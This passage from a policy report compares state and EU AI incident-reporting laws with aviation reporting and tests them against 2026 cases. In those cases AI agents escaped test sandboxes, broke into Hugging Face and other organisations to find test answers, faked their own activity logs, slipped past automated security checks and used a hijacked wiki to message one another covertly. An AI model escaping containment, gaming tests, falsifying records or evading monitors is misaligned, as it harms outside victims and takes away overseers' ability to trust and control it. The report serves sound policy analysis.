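- the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote in those parts that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He did not mention the definition of an incident there. He then convened a group of experts, which in June 2025 recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

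The same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 to put that group's recommendations into law. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a version in which two of the four kinds of incident required no harm and the deception provision had no risk test.

| Kind of incident | Text of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results |
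| Catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

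Lowering the number of deaths widened the definition of a catastrophe, but other changes narrowed it. If a model defrauded two million people of $1,000 each, the July version could have treated the frauds as a single scheme, whereas under the enacted text the developer could argue that they were two million separate incidents. The July version also covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included a model that a criminal directs through each step. The enacted law applies only to frontier models, though it encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller ones.

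Even the July text did not make a newly discovered capability reportable as an incident. It defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's ability to do certain things, such as evade its developer's control, but used the term only to define catastrophic risk. The committee proposed that developers also set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Under the enacted law, a large developer must describe its thresholds in a published safety framework and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It does not have to report when a model crosses a threshold between releases.

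### The reasons for the harm requirement

By September, amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee listed this among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gave no separate reason for it. Other concessions included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revised text had appeared in print only the week before, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) attributes significant changes to the California bill to pressure from powerful AI developers, but does not single out the harm requirement. One powerful developer, Anthropic, publicly supported the bill.

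The committee also reproduces much of a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. On incident reporting, the three business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. They did not argue in that passage that only harmful events should be reportable. But they were writing about the September text, which already included the harm requirement, so the letter is weak evidence of what they had asked for earlier.

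One argument in the letter could justify the change. The groups objected to the bill's whistleblower protections and called for a "brightline threshold", because researchers working on new technology may disagree about what counts as a risk. An injury is usually easier to recognize than an increase in risk. Without some test of seriousness, a developer with thousands of agents might also have had to report every minor instance of an agent deceiving its monitors.

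This argument is weaker for model weights. The theft of a frontier model is a distinct and obviously dangerous event, and developers would presumably have to report one only rarely. The July wording was broad enough to cover an employee who opened a file without permission, but the legislature could have excluded such cases without making injury a condition of reporting. The deception provision became less clear-cut, because the new risk test depends on the kind of judgement that the business groups wanted to avoid.

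The committee still described the purpose of reporting as finding potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The enacted definition partly serves this purpose, because a report of one injury after a loss of control could help prevent a much larger disaster. It does not help when the first harmful event is itself the catastrophe.

### New York's hazard-based definition and its replacement

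New York's legislature passed a broader law in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies, defines a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an incident of four listed kinds that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The four kinds closely followed SB 1047:

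- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- critical failure of any technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a model

This definition was clearly hazard-based. A theft of weights could be reportable on the day the developer learned of it, as could a safeguard failure that had hurt nobody. But the definition required "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which raises some of the same difficulties as California's deception provision. Unlike that provision, it did not require the increase to be material or the model to deceive anyone.

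Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace New York's RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, Route Fifty reported. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under the compromise, she signed the original bill in December 2025 and the legislature then rewrote it. The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident word for word. Legislators kept their shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and gained a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

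The table compares three of these texts, supposing that a frontier developer runs the break-in agent on its own model.

| What the agent does | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns a reliable method on practice machines, as part of its assigned work | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Tries to enter a stranger's server and fails | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
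| Deletes a stranger's records | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable, as a loss of control that damaged property | Not reportable, unless someone is injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Deceives its developer to hide the break-in from monitoring | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

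The original RAISE Act would have done the most to expose near misses. It probably would not have required the company to report the method itself, because the agent was doing what the company had asked and no control had failed. Like SB 1047, it tied reporting to incidents, and a skill that nobody has yet misused is hard to describe as an incident.

The amended RAISE Act keeps a legislative finding that prompt incident reports help the government monitor "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The definition that follows does not mention capabilities. A regulator could cite the finding to support a broad reading of "materially increased catastrophic risk", but could not use it to remove the requirement of death or injury from the other provisions.

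### Illinois and the differences that remain

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

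| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
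| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The different triggers matter most for deception. In California, a developer that spends two months investigating whether a deception materially increased catastrophic risk could claim it had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so a long investigation is a weaker excuse for reporting late. All three states let developers amend a report later, which partly addresses the business groups' complaint about incomplete facts.

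The Illinois audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and risk summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor would look at incidents only indirectly, because each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. The audit might therefore miss an incident that the company had failed to report.

The states also differ in how easily they could revise the definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "critical safety incident". New York's regulator can make rules on how the law works, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The agencies in New York and Illinois must also include any recommended changes to the law in their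 annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029. Proposals to amend SB 53 already exist.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires some developers to report on risk even when no incident has occurred. A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office.

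A company may use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. The committee wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, when the public has no transparency report. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of these risks, which no major developer was doing at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The September amendments made the summaries of these assessments confidential. The business groups still objected that a report every three months was unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information from the state.

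This provision is the one in SB 53 most likely to cover a latent capability. Suppose a large developer uses the break-in agent on its own networks, tests it, and concludes that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage if it escaped. The developer's next summary should include that conclusion, even though the agent hasn't harmed or deceived anyone.

The summaries have several gaps:

- **Only assessments that exist.** The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and must follow that framework, but SB 53 does not prescribe how often or how thoroughly it should test. A skill acquired since the last assessment would be missing from the summary.
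- **Only catastrophic risk.** A method of breaking into small companies one at a time might never threaten $1 billion in damage from a single incident.
- **Only internal use.** After release, a large developer must publish a new risk summary only when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version". A customer's agent can learn from its own notes without any change to the model. Companies that merely use frontier models have no reporting duties under SB 53.
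- **Only large developers.** A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but does not have to send these summaries.

SB 53's rules for deployment and internal use may not cover models given to outside testers. The law does not treat giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report. It is unclear whether the testers' work counts as the developer's internal use.

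SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and publish anonymized information about them every year from 2027, but does not require it to do either for the summaries. The law also expressly allows the office to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's law expressly lets its office share both. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the agency's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

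Employees may also report dangers to the state. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but no harm needs to have occurred. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside experts a developer hires to attack its models and look for dangerous capabilities.

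## How did these definitions classify the escaped-agent incidents of 2026?

No law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the break-ins that their AI agents carried out in 2026. In California, the main reason was that the agents had injured nobody. In the EU, it was an exemption for research and testing, which could have removed the duty to report even if the AI Act had counted near misses as serious incidents. The public learned of the break-ins because one victim and then the two developers chose to announce them.

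### What happened and who found it

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment with no internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July.

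Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI built for internal research, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents obtained some private data, but OpenAI said it found no sign of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

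The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests had left them connected, so they reached the organisations without breaking out of the test environment. For most of each run they treated the real targets as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

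Another case came to light around the start of September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used roughly 18,000 posts on it to pass messages to one another.

| Case | When it began | Who found it first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 9 July, after warning signs in May | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
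| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and the German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

### SB 53's three harm-based provisions

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 don't fit these cases because they require harm that did not occur. For example, unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

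The agents' conduct fits the law's provision on catastrophes, which lists cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, because nobody at either company directed these attacks. But the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion for the provision to apply, and no estimate comes near that.

The provision on loss of control comes closest to covering the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, from inside an environment built to contain them, which most people would call a loss of control. When California legislators raised the question in August, OpenAI's John Lindsay said that the term has technical and legal meanings, which depend partly on whether humans could contain the model, and that he couldn't classify the case until OpenAI had finished investigating. His answer made no legal difference, because a loss of control is reportable only if it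 kills or injures someone.

Anthropic's cases would be harder to classify even without the injury requirement. Its models attacked a target as instructed, but the target was real. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The company's Kyla Guru also told legislators that one of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 requires reports only on frontier models.

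### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth provision, on deception, requires no harm, but an incident must meet all of its elements. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face case against each element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a legal think tank. They concluded that the case might meet one or more elements, but it was far less clear that it met them all.

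Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have been deceptive, since they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they also thought the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Evidence published on 26 August makes deception more likely. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI behaviour, investigated the case with OpenAI's permission. They found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the investigators also found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies while making less effort to avoid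 humans. Falsifying a log is a much clearer case of deceiving a developer than breaking out of a test environment.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack an assigned target in a closed environment and had not asked them to escape. The exclusion would suit a test like one KQED describes from April, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed system, and it succeeded.

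The exclusion also should not cover what the agents did during training, because training is not an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training runs in May, weeks before the test that led to the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy in this case. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injury, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Greater hacking skill raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in capability. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed. After describing it this way, the company would find it awkward to argue that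 the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk. The escape also undermined OpenAI's earlier risk assessments if they assumed that its isolated environments would hold.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the provision requires a company to know in advance what a report is supposed to help the government find out. The timing of the investigation supports their objection. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report, but the best evidence of deception came out more than five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

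### What California's officials said

On 10 August two California State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, described the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and a similar case at Meta. He acknowledged that the state had learned of them from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). When committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through the state's portal, Snow replied that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold".

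Snow did not say which threshold he meant or mention the deception provision, the only one that might have applied. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing deaths, injuries and the billion dollars in damage. The Assembly's background paper and KQED's article also describe SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, without mentioning deception. Snow's testimony is therefore good evidence of the Office's conclusion but weak evidence that it had considered deception. He testified 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings.

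The Office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That principle would reasonably exclude a case in which a criminal stole an AI company's payroll records, but it does not settle this case, because the company's own models were the attackers.

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. The bill's definition supports him, because the incident involved two events it listed: a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The second might also have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Wiener's claim is not certain, however, because SB 1047 also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that much as it could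 dispute the risk test in SB 53, but with a weaker argument, because SB 1047 did not include the word "materially".

Wiener also has an interest in the answer because he wrote the bill and is running for Congress. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the OpenAI case, even without SB 1047. Its loss-of-control provision also counted damage to money or property, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. Given METR and Redwood's findings, the deception provision would probably have applied too, because the draft had no risk test.

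### The same facts under Article 3(49)

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't fit the break-ins much better. The Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, but it is the best indication of how the Commission interprets the four harms.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins |
|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | None known |
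| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and a site for sharing AI models may not be critical infrastructure |
| (c) Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the agents took personal data, but the draft counts only infringements on a large scale |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Repair costs, but no known property that can no longer serve its purpose |

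Point (c) is the most likely to apply, because several hundred rows of a company's data could include personal details protected by EU law. Neither company has published enough about the data to show whether it included any.

The OECD's looser definition gives a different result. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor, labels the Hugging Face case an incident rather than a hazard, on the ground that the attack disrupted infrastructure. The OECD says the monitor's entries do not represent its official views, but the label is defensible because an ordinary AI incident under the OECD's definition need not involve serious or irreversible disruption.

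The Next Web notes that Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies only once the model involved is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in.

The German wiki incident is the only one for which OpenAI is known to have filed a report with the European Commission, although the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so it may have been following the Code or being cautious. A filing under Article 3(49) would be hard to explain from the published facts.

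### The argument over research and testing

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October.

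Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. None of these topics depends on whether the break-ins were serious incidents. The Act's concept of systemic risk is much wider than its definition of an incident. It includes loss of control and cyber offence, according to a Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026).

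Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded in August that the case therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the interview.

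An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing argument. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption depends on whether the testing came before the model reached the market, and an escaped agent may affect a market without anyone having offered it for sale or use there. But the Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since legislators presumably exempted research on the assumption that it would stay inside the laboratory. The argument for the exemption is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model, because GPT-5.6 Sol may already have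 been on the market when OpenAI ran the test.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, and that these could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

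### Which parts of the definitions failed

The harm requirement made more difference in California than in the EU. The table supposes that lawmakers removed it and changed nothing else.

| Case | Result without a harm requirement | Remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI under SB 53 | Probably reportable as a loss of control | The law does not define "loss of control" |
| Anthropic under SB 53 | Arguable | The models were following instructions; one was not a frontier model |
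| OpenAI under the AI Act | Uncertain | The exemption for testing; the main model was never on the market |
| Anthropic under the AI Act | Uncertain | The exemption for testing |

The EU could therefore restore the words "might have led" from its 2021 proposal and still receive no report of a similar case. The exemption excludes from reporting the setting where developers are most likely to discover what a new model can do. California's law has no equivalent gap because its narrow exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception provision.

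Neither change would have led a developer to report incidents it did not know about. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, but the company did not discover it until July, so even the broadest definition would have produced no report in those three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI's case is more complicated because a team there saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. When agents' activity disrupted an internal system in early July, the leaders who responded did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen. They fixed some of the weaknesses, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings.

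A hazard-based law could have required a report in late May, because agents had already defeated a control meant to keep them offline. It would have worked only if the team's knowledge counted as the company's, or if the team had told whoever files the reports.

### What voluntary disclosure revealed

Voluntary disclosure produced much more information in this case than SB 53 would have required. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published their own findings. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than an incident's date and a brief summary. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

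The companies decided what to reveal and when. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

The disclosures also depended on a sequence of events that could easily have been interrupted. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI published after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, so the company might have discovered the break-in anyway, but nobody can know whether it would have told the public. KQED cautioned in July that silence from other developers did not show that their models had never escaped, and Meta's disclosure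 soon confirmed this.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, quotes a warning that regulation could unintentionally discourage voluntary reports and leave governments less informed. The risk is real, but it already exists without a duty to report. Since OpenAI came forward, a nonprofit has sued it, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies. This may make other developers less willing to disclose similar cases.

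The results were mixed for learning about capabilities. Anthropic's test of Mythos had already shown in April that a model could break out of an isolated system when asked. The Hugging Face case showed that agents would do so unasked, and that they could do more together than any one of them could alone. Agents left their discoveries where others could read them, so many agents could use a method that one had found. A test of a single agent could easily miss this. OpenAI saw signs of this in late May and published them in late August, six weeks after the agents broke into another company.

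## How does aviation collect reports of events that harmed nobody?

Aviation rules require airlines and others to report certain events, such as a fire in flight or a landing on the wrong runway, even if nobody is harmed. Separate confidential systems let pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Several researchers want a version of one system or the other for AI, but both depend on somebody noticing a danger, which is difficult when the danger is a new capability.

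### Which harmless events are on the list

The international definitions come from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards on accident investigation from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Malta's accident investigator, BAAI, reproduces them in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, and the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka does so in *Aircraft accident and incidents*. The US rule, 49 CFR 830, is similar. The EU uses a broader term, "occurrence".

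| Term | Source | Test | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Annex 13 and 49 CFR 830 | Death, serious injury or significant damage to the aircraft | Yes |
| Incident | Annex 13 and 49 CFR 830 | Any other occurrence in operating an aircraft that "affects or could affect" safety | No |
| Serious incident | Annex 13 | An incident in circumstances that indicate "a high probability of an accident" | No |
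| Occurrence | EU Regulation 376/2014 | A safety-related event that endangers people or aircraft, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed" | No |

The US definition of an incident is about as broad as the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to report. Under the current text in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, of any accident and of any event on a list of "serious incidents". The list includes:

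- a fire in flight
- a failure of the flight controls
- an engine failure that throws out debris anywhere except through the exhaust
- the loss of all information from more than half of certain cockpit displays
- an airliner taking off from or landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway
- a collision-avoidance alert that the crew had to obey to avert a substantial risk of collision

The operator doesn't have to judge how dangerous most of these events were. An airliner that lands on an empty taxiway has had a serious incident, even if no passenger notices. The first notification is also brief. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but only has to file one about a harmless incident if the NTSB asks.

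The collision alert is on the list even though it is a safeguard that worked. The AI Incident Database usually excludes an event if a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. AAIA, Hong Kong's accident investigator, takes a middle course. To decide whether an incident was serious, it first asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident. It then considers the defences that worked or were still in place, such as crew training, alarms and backup systems, and ignores those that failed. If several of the remaining defences would have had to fail together for an accident to happen, the incident is ordinary. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented an accident, the incident is serious.

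This test would suit the AI agent that has learned to break into networks. Suppose the company's monitoring software stops the agent just before it logs in to a stranger's server with a stolen password. The event would be serious if the monitor was the last defence, but probably not if the server also had several other protections the agent couldn't bypass.

### How the NTSB widened its list and then narrowed it

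In a rule published in the Federal Register (2010), the NTSB began requiring reports of several kinds of events even when they harm nobody, including display failures, wrong-runway landings and collision alerts. Five commenters warned that requiring reports of collision alerts would produce an unmanageable number of them. The NTSB replied that this was not a persuasive reason to forgo the reports, especially if serious incidents proved more common than expected.

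The NTSB had proposed requiring reports of any alert that made a crew manoeuvre to keep a safe distance from other aircraft, but its final rule covered only alerts involving a "substantial risk of collision". The NTSB conceded that this phrase was somewhat subjective, so it gave examples, such as an alert that reverses an earlier instruction to climb or descend. SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a similar judgement, but California has given developers no such examples.

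The 2010 rule also covered every collision alert in class A airspace, the high-altitude zone where controllers keep aircraft apart. After five years of reports, the NTSB better understood which encounters set off alerts and concluded that it no longer needed a report of every alert. The NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015) removed the class A requirement, with support from airline and pilot groups. California narrowed SB 53 before any developer had filed a report, so legislators had no comparable evidence of how many reports the broader wording would have produced.

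Two commenters on the original 2008 proposal suggested that the NTSB get its reports of collision alerts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The NTSB refused because government inspectors had found that incidents were repeatedly unreported or misclassified. This supports Wei and Heim's warning that regulators may avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad.

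### Europe's duty on individuals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report. Pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and people who design or manufacture aircraft must report, within 72 hours, certain occurrences that may represent a significant risk to safety. They normally report to their own organisation, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Reportable occurrences include structural defects and "potential for collisions". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists them in detail.

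People may also voluntarily report anything else they perceive as an actual or potential hazard. But if the report may involve a safety risk, the organisation must pass it on.

A rule like the EU's could have made a difference at OpenAI, where a team saw agents gain forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Engineers on that team would have had three days to report what they saw, and the company would have had to pass the report to the authorities even if its leaders had not understood why it mattered.

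Under the regulation, employers may not penalise people for what they report, and authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they know of only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

The European Parliament and the Council wrote in the regulation's preamble that "purely reactive systems" had proved of limited use for making further improvements. Ten years later, the same institutions adopted the AI Act, which counts an event as a serious incident only if it has already caused harm.

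### From a pilot's mistake to a hazard alert

The US confidential reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, on 1 December 1974. Everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

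The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA soon decided that the programme would work better if NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, received and analysed the raw reports. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened at NASA in April 1976.

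Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. They may describe something that happened or simply a hazardous situation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
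3. They remove all identifying details and send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, as proof of filing.
4. They add the edited account to a public database and destroy the original.

The system is therefore confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is until it has finished with the report.

The returned strip can protect a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

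- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

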